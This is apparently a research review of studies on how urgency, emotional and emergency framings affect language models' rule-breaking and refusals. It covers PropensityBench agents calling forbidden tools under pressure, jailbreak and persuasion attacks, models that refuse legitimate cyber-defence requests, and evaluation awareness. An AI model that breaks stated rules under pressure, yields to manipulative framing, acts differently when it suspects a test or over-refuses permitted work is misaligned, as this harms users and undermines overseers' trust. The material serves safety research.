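*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twelve models would use a forbidden tool when the permitted one stopped working. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, chemical security, biosecurity and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself or gathers resources without permission. Language models wrote the scenarios, and 54 human reviewers checked them for realism and coherence.

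Each scenario follows the same steps:

1. The model receives a job, such as cryptography specialist, along with a legitimate task and a set of tools. Its instructions explain that two of the tools can complete the task, but forbid one of them and describe the harm it would cause.
2. The model collects the information it needs and tries the permitted tool, which always returns an error. The instructions say that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so there is nothing for the model to correct.
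3. The model can try again, give up for now or call the forbidden tool. A round lasts up to twelve turns.
4. If the model hasn't called the forbidden tool by the end of the round, a message increases the pressure and a new round begins. There are twelve such messages, so a run can last thirteen rounds.

A model can obey the rule only by leaving the task unfinished. The tools are simulated and do no real harm. The forbidden tool needs no input from the model, so a model can fail a chemistry scenario without knowing or writing any chemistry.

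The main measure, the PropensityScore, is the share of scenarios in which the model calls the forbidden tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues average it over the four domains with equal weight.

### What the time messages contain

Every run applies one of six kinds of pressure: time, financial loss, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own operation, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. Each kind has five components, and each component has eleven levels, from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (catastrophe). The experiment uses levels 1 to 9. For time, the two ends of that range are as follows:

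| Component | Level 1 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Time left before the deadline | Over six months | Under an hour |
| Loss caused by delay | Under 5% of operations | Over 95% of operations |
| Stated urgency | Standard | 50 times standard |
| Resources offered | 105% of normal | Over 2,000% of normal |
| Longest gap between progress checks | One month | One second |

The senders also become more senior, from an automated notification in the first message to a board member or founder in the last. Even the time condition therefore combines a deadline with authority, close supervision and a threatened loss. None of these involves danger to anyone's life, so the condition is an urgency framing rather than an emergency framing.

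### Rates with and without pressure

The table gives PropensityScores for all twelve models. The figures under pressure pool the six kinds.

| Model | No pressure, all domains | Pressure, all domains | Pressure, chemistry | Pressure, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 11.7% | 14.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 10.3% | 31.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 27.7% | 51.1% |
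| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 43.8% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 74.1% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 57.1% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 16.2% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 70.7% | 78.7% |
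| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 43.5% | 55.5% |

On average, the score rose by 28 percentage points under pressure, an odds ratio of about 3.9. Every model used the forbidden tool more often in cyber scenarios than in chemistry ones. Sehwag and colleagues speculate that extensive training on code makes models quicker to spot shortcuts in cyber tasks. The main results don't include rates without pressure for each domain, so the gap may have existed before the models received any pressure messages.

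The name of the forbidden tool also made a large difference. The rates in the table come from runs where the name suggested harm. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the same tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings in the instructions, the average score rose from 43.5% to 63.2% in chemistry scenarios and from 55.5% to 70.0% in cyber scenarios.

### Time compared with the other pressures

Time ranked fourth of the six, though the averages are close together.

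| Kind of pressure | Average PropensityScore |
|---|---|
| Financial loss | 49.0% |
| Weaker oversight | 48.2% |
| Scarce resources | 48.2% |
| Time | 46.4% |
| Threat to the agent's operation | 45.3% |
| Offer of more power | 42.8% |

Individual models differed more. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 55.2% of scenarios when the messages described weaker oversight and in 44.4% when they stressed time. Of the six kinds of pressure, time produced the highest scores for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only by about a point or less.

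The ranking can't show how much a deadline matters, because all six kinds of pressure include one. Sehwag and colleagues added the shrinking deadline to every message so that time would seem to pass naturally. In one published run on weaker oversight, Gemini 2.0 Flash cited both a 96-hour deadline and a 9% risk of detection to explain its choice. The ranking therefore compares a deadline plus more time pressure with a deadline plus something else. The averages would be similar if the deadline caused most of the rule-breaking, but also if none of the messages mattered much and the models grew more likely to break the rule as the permitted tool kept failing.

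The timing of the forbidden choices gives little support to the idea that a close deadline prompts them. On average, 34.9% of a model's forbidden choices came before any pressure message, and another 23.3% came after the first message, when the deadline was more than six months away. The share that came after the last two messages, when less than an hour was left, was 3.6%.

Part of that decline is automatic, because a run ends once the model uses the forbidden tool, so fewer runs reach the later messages. A rough correction is possible for GPT-4o, which gave way more gradually than most models. Its published figures imply that it chose the forbidden tool in about 11% of the runs still going after the first message, but in only about 5% and 4% of those still going after the last two. The late runs may be the ones in which GPT-4o was least likely to use the tool, so an hour's deadline could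 still have some effect. But a message with almost no urgency was enough to produce many of the violations.

### Thirteen rounds against one

The unpressured score comes from a single round, while the pressured score counts a forbidden choice in any of up to thirteen rounds. The extra rounds would raise the score even if the messages had no effect. The calculated rates in the table use the formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the unpressured score and K = 13.

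| Model | One round, no pressure | Thirteen independent rounds at that rate (calculated) | Up to thirteen rounds with pressure (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.5% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 38.7% | 77.8% |

The calculation overstates the effect of repetition because the rounds of a run are not independent, so the messages could still account for part of the measured rise in Claude or GPT-4o. Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than independent repetition would predict, so its result is the best evidence that something in the later rounds changed the model's behaviour. The cause may not be the messages, since the record of failed attempts also grows with each round.

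In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) define urgent wording in a prompt separately from the pressure that builds up when an agent runs out of permitted ways to finish its task. In a preliminary test on travel planning, they extended the work beyond fifty steps or made the tools unreliable, without adding urgent messages, and agents met fewer of the task's constraints. Some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes in a longer and harder task, but the result is a reason to doubt that the content of the messages explains all of the *PropensityBench* results.

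A better control would run all thirteen rounds with the same failing tool and replace the pressure with neutral messages. The *PropensityBench* scenario files already contain neutral messages, so this would require little new material. A second version could state the deadline only in the time condition.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) also compares agents in simulated economies with and without pressure from another character to break a rule. Pressure raised the violation rate by 6 to 19 percentage points in five of eight models. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini, and the rate was about 2 points lower with pressure in GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. The tasks were financial, but the results suggest that pressure on agents, like urgency in chat, affects models differently.

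### Using a forbidden tool and answering a user

An agent using a forbidden tool under a deadline is different from a chatbot answering a user who claims an emergency. In *PropensityBench*, the agent's task is legitimate, the prompt states the rule against using the tool, and the tool does the same harm whether or not the deadline is real. A user who claims an emergency asks for the restricted content itself. The model usually has to recognise from its training that the content is restricted, then decide whether the story is true and whether it would justify an answer.

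The consequences of obeying the rule also differ. An agent that obeys leaves a task unfinished and an organisation with a loss, while a chatbot that obeys could let someone die, if the user is honest. A person might well refuse to break a safety rule to finish a late report but agree to break it to save a dying stranger, so a model's behaviour under a deadline is a poor guide to its behaviour when a life is at risk.

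When Sehwag and colleagues asked the agent models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average. The same models used those tools in 10.5% to 79.0% of the pressured scenarios. A model can evidently identify a rule and still break it, so a chatbot under pressure could plausibly answer a request it had identified as restricted. In that case, asking the chatbot about its rules would not reveal the problem.

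We can't predict the size or even the direction of such an effect from the agent scores. In the forum experiment on short prefixes, a statement of urgency lowered compliance or left it nearly unchanged. The order of the domains may not carry over to chatbots either. An agent can call a tool with a chemical purpose in one short command, whereas a chatbot answering a chemistry question has to write out the dangerous content, which is what developers mainly train chatbots to refuse.

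### Cyber defenders who say they are authorised

Cyber defenders can honestly claim urgency because they often need help during an attack, but they ask about the same techniques as the attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 chat requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refused 12.2% of the requests. All of these refusals were mistakes, because every request served a permitted defence.

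The models refused more often when students mentioned their authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the rest, an odds ratio for compliance of about 0.47. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models treat the justification either as a sign that the request is sensitive or as a familiar trick, since attackers often claim to be security researchers.

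The students chose what to write, however, so the comparison can't show that the claim caused the refusals. Someone asking for a password-guessing tool has reason to mention authorisation, unlike someone asking how to reset a firewall rule, and would probably be refused more often with or without the claim.

Campbell and colleagues tried to address this by having a model remove the signals of authorisation from refused requests. The refusal rate for the group then fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they reworded only requests that a model had already refused, so the rate could not rise. Larsen's repeated runs suggest that a few of these requests might have been accepted on a second try without rewording. The study did not resend the refused requests unchanged or reword the accepted ones, which would have provided a comparison.

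The groups are also smaller than the total suggests. Based on the published rates, only about 6% of the requests, or roughly 140, included a signal of authorisation. The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, is for requests that combined such a signal with attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", and the same calculation puts that group at only about ten requests.

The way refusals were counted adds more doubt. A program searched the responses for set phrases, including warnings about misuse, so a full answer with such a warning would count as a refusal. In a check on 200 responses, the program labelled 50% as refusals and human annotators labelled 35%. If models add more warnings when a user mentions authorisation, part of the gap between 21.8% and 11.6% could come from mislabelled answers.

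### No separate result for live attacks

The competition requests come from people under real time pressure, but Campbell and colleagues did not test whether urgency changed the response. They labelled each request as active, preventative or post-incident work but report no refusal rates for the three labels. Students working under attack wrote both the requests with authorisation and those without it, so comparing the two does not measure the effect of urgency.

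Differences in the models' refusal rates between tasks probably reflect the techniques and vocabulary involved more than any emergency. The models refused 18.9% of the requests classed as incident response, compared with 12.2% overall, but the classification relied on words such as "breach" and "forensic", which describe the subject of a request and not how soon the user needs an answer. They refused 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system's configuration, a task that defenders can do long before an attack.

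Stated purpose can change how a model responds to a cyber request. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give an example in which three leading models refused a request with one preamble but complied when a different preamble introduced the same actions. The preambles differed in the user's apparent intent rather than in urgency, and one example can't show how common such reversals are. Linder and colleagues propose that models judge cyber requests by their technical content and disregard the stated purpose. A model that followed this rule strictly would treat a claimed live attack as irrelevant. This would protect against invented emergencies, but real defenders would gain nothing by explaining their situation.

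Urgency may have little room to increase cyber agents' compliance because it is often already high. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to test for security flaws in realistic copies of websites from sensitive sectors such as government, healthcare and the power grid. Six refused at most 5% of the tasks, although Jones and colleagues consider refusal the right response in these sectors. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%.

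Brief searches found no experiment that adds urgency to otherwise identical cyber requests. Researchers could easily build one from the competition data by testing each request in four versions: alone, with a neutral sentence, with a deadline, and with a statement that an attack is under way. Adding a second set of requests that are clearly for attacks would show whether any gain for defenders also helped attackers.

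### Deadlines and accidents in chemistry requests

The chat evidence on chemistry comes mainly from the Wharton studies of time limits. These studies used requests about lidocaine and regulated drugs, which are at the milder end of hazardous chemistry, and did not test any about chemical weapons. The 0DIN disclosure also included an illegal-drug test, but no baseline without the framing.

General studies of persuasion don't fill the gap if they report only an average over many topics. For instance, the small rise that Panda and Rai found under fearful wording on HarmBench could come entirely from topics other than chemical and biological weapons. Even a separate score for that topic would combine chemistry with biology, and it would be based on far fewer requests than the overall average.

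*PropensityBench* treats chemistry as a separate domain, with 242 scenarios on topics such as obtaining materials, storing them and avoiding detection. Its tables don't give a score for time pressure in chemistry alone, but a plot shows broadly similar patterns within each domain for all six kinds of pressure. No user in these scenarios reports a poisoning or asks for help after an accident.

None of the studies described here isolates how a claimed poisoning, spill or need for an antidote affects a model's response to a hazardous-chemistry request. The deadline result can't be assumed to apply, because an accident also changes what the user can reasonably ask. Someone exposed to an unknown substance may need to know what it probably is and how it affects the body, some of which a model might otherwise handle cautiously. A fair test would pair each accident claim with two requests, one for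 information useful in treatment and one for production details, and compare the responses with those to the same requests after a neutral sentence. A model that handled the claim well would answer more of the treatment requests and no more of the production requests.

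## Model families, model size and reasoning models

In one experiment, the same alarming stories tripled one model's rate of harmful answers and left another's unchanged. Developers train their models on different data and to different rules. A larger model may follow an appeal better, or may recognise a restricted request more reliably. A reasoning model can consider a claimed emergency in a written chain of thought before it answers. Few experiments vary training, model size or reasoning separately.

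### Ten models after the same stories

Kuznetsov and colleagues put stressful stories or neutral passages in the system prompt. They collected 2,600 responses per model with the short stories and 1,040 with the neutral passages, and also sent each model the 520 requests alone. The table gives the share of harmful answers. The rates for neutral and stressful text are calculated from the published differences and odds ratios.

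| Model | Request alone | Neutral text | Stressful text | Odds ratio, stressful against neutral (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.12% | 1.25% | 3.77% | 3.09 (1.73 to 5.54) |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.54% | 0.87% | 2.27% | 2.66 (1.31 to 5.38) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38% | 0.19% | 0.42% | 2.21 (0.49 to 9.96) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77% | 0.77% | 1.65% | 2.17 (1.02 to 4.63) |
| Command R7B | 0.96% | 1.83% | 3.15% | 1.75 (1.06 to 2.90) |
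| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.54% | 1.54% | 2.50% | 1.64 (0.95 to 2.85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.27% | 1.40 (0.29 to 6.75) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.12% | 6.44% | 8.69% | 1.38 (1.04 to 1.83) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.46% | 2.50% | 3.23% | 1.30 (0.83 to 2.03) |
| Phi-4 | 0.00% | 0.19% | 0.15% | 0.80 (0.15 to 4.37) |

Compliance rose significantly in five models: Qwen3-8B, Mistral Medium, Gemini 3 Flash, Command R7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that safety training may make GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast partly resistant to emotional manipulation. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku gave too few harmful answers to tell whether this is true of them. GPT-5 mini gave two after neutral text and seven after stressful text, and Claude Haiku gave two and eleven. Those counts are compatible with a large fall in the odds of compliance, but also with a rise of nearly sevenfold in GPT-5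 mini and tenfold in Claude Haiku. Claude Haiku's estimated odds ratio is slightly higher than Gemini's, but only Gemini's is significant, because Gemini gave more harmful answers. Both GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku almost never complied with these requests, whether the text was neutral or stressful.

The ten models may not have differed at all in their response to stress. Cochran's Q, which tests whether estimates vary by more than chance would produce, is about 10.3 for these odds ratios, with nine degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.33). A single odds ratio of about 1.6 in every model would explain the spread reasonably well. With a stricter significance threshold to allow for ten separate tests, only Qwen3-8B's odds ratio is clearly significant, and Mistral Medium's is borderline.

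Qwen3-8B's lead also depends on the choice of control. It complied less often after neutral text than with the request alone, so its rise under stress looks larger when measured against neutral text. Command R7B complied more often after neutral text, so its rise looks smaller. Measured against the request alone, the odds ratio for stress is about 1.8 in Qwen3-8B and 3.4 in Command R7B, which reverses their order. These baselines include only eleven and five harmful answers, so neither ranking is very reliable.

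The paper's abstract reports the largest effects in open-weight models, which is true in percentage points. Compliance rose from 2.44% to 3.80% in the five open-weight models and from 0.71% to 1.42% in the five proprietary ones. However, the proprietary group had the larger odds ratio, about 2.0 compared with 1.6 for the open-weight group. Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly half of the open-weight group's harmful answers after stressful stories, so the group's average depends heavily on this one permissive model.

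### Similar sizes, different developers

Kuznetsov and colleagues tested two models from Google but only one from each of the other developers, so they could hardly separate a developer's general approach from the quirks of one model. Panda and Rai's experiment on eleven tones included several models of similar size. Their results by model pool all eleven tones, and probably count a request as answered if any of its eleven versions succeeded. These results therefore show how readily a model complies after some emotional or social rewording. Panda and Rai give no results by model for fearful wording alone.

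Among the smaller models, compliance with rewritten HarmBench requests was 64.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 45.5% for Qwen 2.5 3B and 7.0% for Phi-4-mini. Among the largest open-weight models, compliance was 63.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 7.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a ninefold difference between models of almost the same size.

A model's developer is not a much better predictor of compliance. Llama 3.1 8B complied 19.5% of the time, less than a third as often as Llama 3.2 3B, a slightly later model from the same company. Finding out how a particular model responds to emotional wording requires testing that model, and probably retesting it after an update.

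An early result suggested a much larger difference between companies. With up to three tries per request, the persuasion prompts of Zeng and colleagues succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. But the comparison may have favoured Anthropic, because the researchers trained their rewriting model on prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5, and prompts that work on one OpenAI model may also suit the next. The three models tested are also long out of date, and later Claude models have sometimes complied. For example, the dilemma method of Chua and colleagues succeeded on 16% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

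### Larger models in one family

The Qwen 2.5 series provides the best evidence on the effect of model size, because Panda and Rai tested seven versions from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows their HarmBench results, with odds ratios calculated from the published rates.

| Qwen 2.5 version | Original request | Eleven templates | Eleven rewrites | Odds ratio, rewrites against original |
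|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 35.5% | 45.5% | 74.0% | 5.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.5% | 15.5% | 34.0% | 3.6 |
| 3 billion | 10.5% | 18.5% | 45.5% | 7.1 |
| 7 billion | 9.0% | 19.0% | 39.0% | 6.5 |
| 14 billion | 0.5% | 3.5% | 14.5% | 34 |
| 32 billion | 0.0% | 3.5% | 15.0% | undefined |
| 72 billion | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 4.9 |

Larger versions gave far fewer harmful answers, although the rate didn't fall with every increase in size. The largest version complied with rewritten requests less than a tenth as often as the smallest, and compliance also generally fell with size in the other two request collections.

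The odds ratios don't decline in the same way. Rewriting multiplied the odds of compliance by about five in both the smallest and the largest version, and by more in several versions between them. The very high value for the 14-billion-parameter version is unreliable because that model answered only one of the 200 original requests. On these figures, larger Qwen models are safer mainly because they refuse more often whatever the wording, and there is no good evidence that the wording affects them proportionally less.

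Meta's models don't follow the Qwen pattern. Llama 3.3 70B complied with rewritten requests more than three times as often as Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, about twice as often on MultiJail and somewhat more often on JailbreakHub. The two models are from different releases, so changes in Meta's training, rather than size, may explain the difference.

In the forum experiment on short prefixes, the urgency prefix lowered compliance by a median of 24.5% in the small models and 15.5% in the large ones. Compliance also changed more in the small models, in either direction, under seven of the other eight prefixes. The exception was the scarcity prefix, which lowered compliance by 1.9% in the small models and 6.2% in the large ones.

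The 9-point gap is weak evidence that small models are more sensitive to a statement of urgency. Each group contains only three models, and the gap may be within the experiment's margin of error. Two of the six models are also versions of gpt-oss, whose compliance fell by about a third under almost any prefix. If the gap is real, a claim of urgency still lowers compliance in large models, but slightly less than in small ones.

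### Are abler models easier to persuade?

Zeng and colleagues argued that models can become more open to persuasion as they become more capable and more helpful. This idea has some merit, because an appeal that mentions a dying relative can affect only a model that represents what the appeal means. A very weak model may treat it as noise.

The paper's data support the claim only weakly. With up to ten tries per request, success rates were at least 92% on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was by far the most capable of the three. It is also hard to attribute the complete failure against Claude to a lack of ability, since Claude 2 was far more capable than Llama 2 7B.

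Tests outside restricted requests suggest the opposite. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), weaker language models were easier to persuade when models tried to change one another's answers to questions. But a model might keep a correct answer because its training covered the subject, which wouldn't help it assess a stranger's claim of an emergency.

Part of the disagreement may come from mixing two quantities, the rate of harmful answers and the change that persuasion causes. The agent tests by Sehwag and colleagues could support either view. Llama 3.1 70B used the forbidden tool less often under pressure than Llama 3.1 8B, but pressure and repeated attempts together raised its rate by 43.5 points, compared with 28.9 for the smaller model.

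### One model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning could make an emergency framing more or less effective. A model that reasons first might notice that the story doesn't fit the request, or it might use the story to justify answering. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle which happens, because the two usually differ in their safety training as well. A cleaner test compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

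*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) compared a reasoning model with a separate ordinary model, and also compared single models with reasoning switched on and off. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-optimised string of near-nonsense to a request. It succeeded on 1% of HarmBench requests to the ordinary Llama 3 8B and on 51% of those to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on a Llama model of the same size. Within single Qwen3 models, turning reasoning on raised the attack's success rate by at most 21.5 percentage points. Much of the 50-point gap between the two Llama-based models therefore probably comes from DeepSeek's retraining rather than from reasoning itself.

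*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used the same switch on larger Qwen3 models, with 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection. The table shows both sets of results.

| Model and test | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, HarmBench with GCG | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HarmBench with GCG | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench with GCG | 18.5% | 25.5% |
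| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench with GCG | 13.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, WildJailbreak | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, WildJailbreak | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Reasoning raised the success rate in every row. Yang also tried three other attacks, and across the Qwen3 models reasoning raised the success rate in nearly all comparisons. However, the HarmBench results for the AutoDAN attack look wrong. Seven of the eight are identical to the AdvBench results and the eighth differs by 0.1 points, which is almost impossible with different requests. Without the AutoDAN results on HarmBench, the success rate rose in 25 of 28 comparisons.

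Yang also read the chains of thought behind the harmful answers. The models often labeled a request illegal or unethical and then answered it for "educational purposes". A claimed emergency would offer a stronger excuse than education does. But Yang's examples suggest that the judges received the chain of thought along with the final answer, so some of the increase may come from models that produced harmful material in their reasoning and then refused.

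None of these attacks involved urgency, fear or danger. Brief searches found no study that switches one model's reasoning on and off while adding an emergency to restricted requests. Such a study would need four conditions (reasoning on or off, with or without the emergency) to separate reasoning's general effect on compliance from its effect on how the model responds to emergencies. Suppose a claimed emergency raises compliance from 10% to 15% with reasoning off and from 20% to 25% with reasoning on. The emergency adds 5 points either way, and its odds ratio is lower with reasoning on (1.33 against 1.59). But a researcher who tested only the emergency prompts would see 15% and 25%, and might conclude that reasoning makes the model easier to deceive.

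Meincke and colleagues ran their countdown experiment on three newer models with reasoning switched off. They could do this test by repeating the experiment with reasoning switched on.

### Claims that reasoning can check

Reasoning helps a model resist a user who insists on a wrong answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions and then had a scripted user push a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion three times. The user just repeated the claim, supported it with a fallacy or expressed it with emotion, such as despair. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each ran with reasoning off and again with reasoning at its maximum setting.

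Without reasoning, Claude adopted the pushed answer in 19.2% of conversations on the hardest logic puzzles, and Luna did so in 12.5%. With maximum reasoning, neither model ever did. Claude's drop is somewhat inflated because some of its longest attempts ran out of space and were excluded. Among conversations completed under both settings, Claude's drop was 7.8 points.

The benefit was less consistent for questions with no correct answer. When the user wanted approval for a personal decision, maximum reasoning lowered Claude's endorsement rate from 44.2% to 25.2%, but Luna's barely changed (91.0% to 89.6%). The researchers attribute the difference between the two kinds of question to whether the model can verify the user's claim. A model can work through a puzzle and find that the user is wrong, but it can't check a personal preference this way.

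Reasoning can test only part of a claimed emergency. A model can't verify by reasoning that the user's child is really unconscious, but it can check whether the requested information would help an unconscious child. If the user asks how to produce a gas rather than how to treat someone who has inhaled it, careful reasoning should expose the mismatch. Reasoning might therefore protect against poorly constructed stories but do little against plausible ones.

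In this study, the scripted user's emotional appeals lowered adoption by 3.2 points compared with plain repetition of the same claim, across the eight models tested without reasoning. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found no significant effect of emotional narratives on two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, in nine decisions that written rules should settle. The estimated shifts were +0.7% and −3.3%, with margins of about ±10 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Neither study involved restricted information.

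Some developers train reasoning models to recall written safety rules and apply them before answering, a method that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. In principle, a rule could specify exactly how to treat an unverified emergency. The effect would depend on the rule, since a model that faithfully applied a generous exception for emergencies would comply more often. The agent tests by Sehwag and colleagues are weak evidence of a benefit, because OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate of forbidden tool use under pressure. But o3-mini, also an OpenAI reasoning model, did worse than two models from other companies. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of training on written rules from other differences between models.

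### Algebra for a user in mortal danger

In the MortalMATH test, a user in danger asks for help with algebra. Lanzeray and colleagues combined ten problems with fifteen situations at five levels of urgency, from a noisy airport to a failed parachute. Each message described the situation and then asked for help with the unrelated problem.

Of the eight models, Llama 3.1 8B reacted most strongly. It withheld the solution in close to 80% of the most urgent cases and often told the user to call for help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also withheld the solution more often as the danger grew. Qwen3-32B almost never withheld it, and more than 90% of its solutions were still correct when the user was described as about to die. Reasoning models took up to 15 seconds to finish, which would delay any advice that came at the end.

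Lanzeray and colleagues suggest that training on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for finishing and never for stopping. The comparison can't establish this. GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model, solved the problems as persistently as Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B can run with reasoning off, but they report no such run. They acknowledge that they lack the training details needed to prove the cause.

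The scoring is also crude. A response counted as a refusal if it lacked a boxed final answer, a format that mathematics models learn to use. Claude and Gemini sometimes opened with a warning to call the emergency services, solved the problem and closed with another warning. Those responses counted as continuing despite the danger, although they gave the user the essential advice first. A response without a box could count as a refusal even if it never mentioned the danger.

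A model might reasonably take the free-fall message for a joke, since somebody in free fall is unlikely to be typing a question about polynomials, and the user mentions the danger only as a side issue. The cases with symptoms of a stroke or an overdose are more troubling, because real users do mention such things in passing.

### Ignoring an emergency and resisting a false one

In a standard refusal experiment, a model that ignores everything users say about danger would look robust, because its compliance would be the same with and without the emergency framing. A model with good judgement could produce the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. In MortalMATH, ignoring the danger would be a failure.

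To resist a false emergency, a model has to recognize the claim, respond in case it is true, and still withhold information that would be dangerous if it were false. For example, it can give first-aid advice for a poisoning without explaining how to make the poison.

Two tests on the same model can show whether it resists exploitation or simply ignores emergencies. If it interrupts a harmless task for an emergency but doesn't release restricted content because of one, it is both attentive and hard to exploit. If it does neither, its refusals show only that the story had no effect. MortalMATH provides the first test. Llama 3.1 8B did well on it, but Kuznetsov and colleagues found that the same model gave more harmful answers than any other in their experiment, and stressful stories raised the number further. Sensitivity to danger may help a model on the first test and hurt it on the second,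 but the two studies presented danger so differently that the contrast is only suggestive.

### When a model suspects a test

A dramatic story attached to a standard harmful request may look like a test, and reasoning models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they suspect they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If this suspicion makes a model refuse, an experiment could underestimate how often the model would comply with a real user.

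Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests from the FORTRESS collection, chosen because they provoked the most suspicion. They collected 500 responses to each request and had a judge model sort them by what Qwen3-32B wrote about being tested in its chain of thought.

| Suspicion in the chain of thought | Share of responses | Refusal rate |
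|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no stated kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The model refused more often when it voiced any suspicion, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the kind of suspicion. A model that treats a request as a test of instruction-following has some reason to comply. Some requests provoke both suspicion and refusal, which explains part of the increase. Weighting all requests equally narrows the gap in refusal rates between no suspicion and suspicion of a safety test from 45 points to 35.

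To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a sentence expressing suspicion of a test into chains of thought that had contained none, then let the model continue. Refusal was 21.9 points higher after a sentence about testing the model's ability to refuse than after one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite direction, apparently because it has "compliance" where it means refusal.) They compared different kinds of suspicion, so the experiment doesn't show how much adding suspicion raises refusal.

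A model's written suspicion that it is being tested may contribute little to its refusals. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, another reasoning model from Alibaba. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that voiced suspicion and the rest of the chain of thought, then held those neurons at their usual level. Voiced suspicion almost disappeared and refusals fell, but refusals also fell in responses that contained no suspicion. The loss of written suspicion explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from a part of the same neurons' output that promotes refusal directly. In this model, suspicion and refusal depend partly on the same neurons, so they can appear together without suspicion causing refusal.

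Feng and colleagues also followed Olmo 3, an open model, through its stages of training. Suspicion of being tested was about equally common after each of the first two stages but much more common after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a typical step in building a reasoning model. Reasoning models may therefore differ from ordinary ones in how often they show this suspicion, which further complicates comparisons between the two.

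Results from other models conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts findings from two groups. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voiced suspicion of being tested had little causal effect in open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusals in Kimi K2.5. Qwen3-32B may be unusually responsive. When researchers inserted sentences voicing this suspicion into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety, and the other seven hardly changed.

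None of these experiments used emergency framings, so nobody has shown that a claimed emergency makes a model suspect a test more often than a plain request does. Such suspicion could bias results in either direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model that detects a test may comply more readily if it infers that nothing real is at stake. An experiment with an implausible emergency would then overstate the danger from real users, but it would understate that danger if suspicion made the model refuse more.

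## Why the framings work or backfire, and what weakens them

Any explanation of these framings has to cover results that point in opposite directions. A prefix about urgency lowered compliance, disaster stories in the system prompt raised it by about one percentage point, and an exam framing did far more than an order to answer. There are four main candidates:

- **Competing objectives:** developers train a model both to help and to refuse, and a plea strengthens the pull towards helping.
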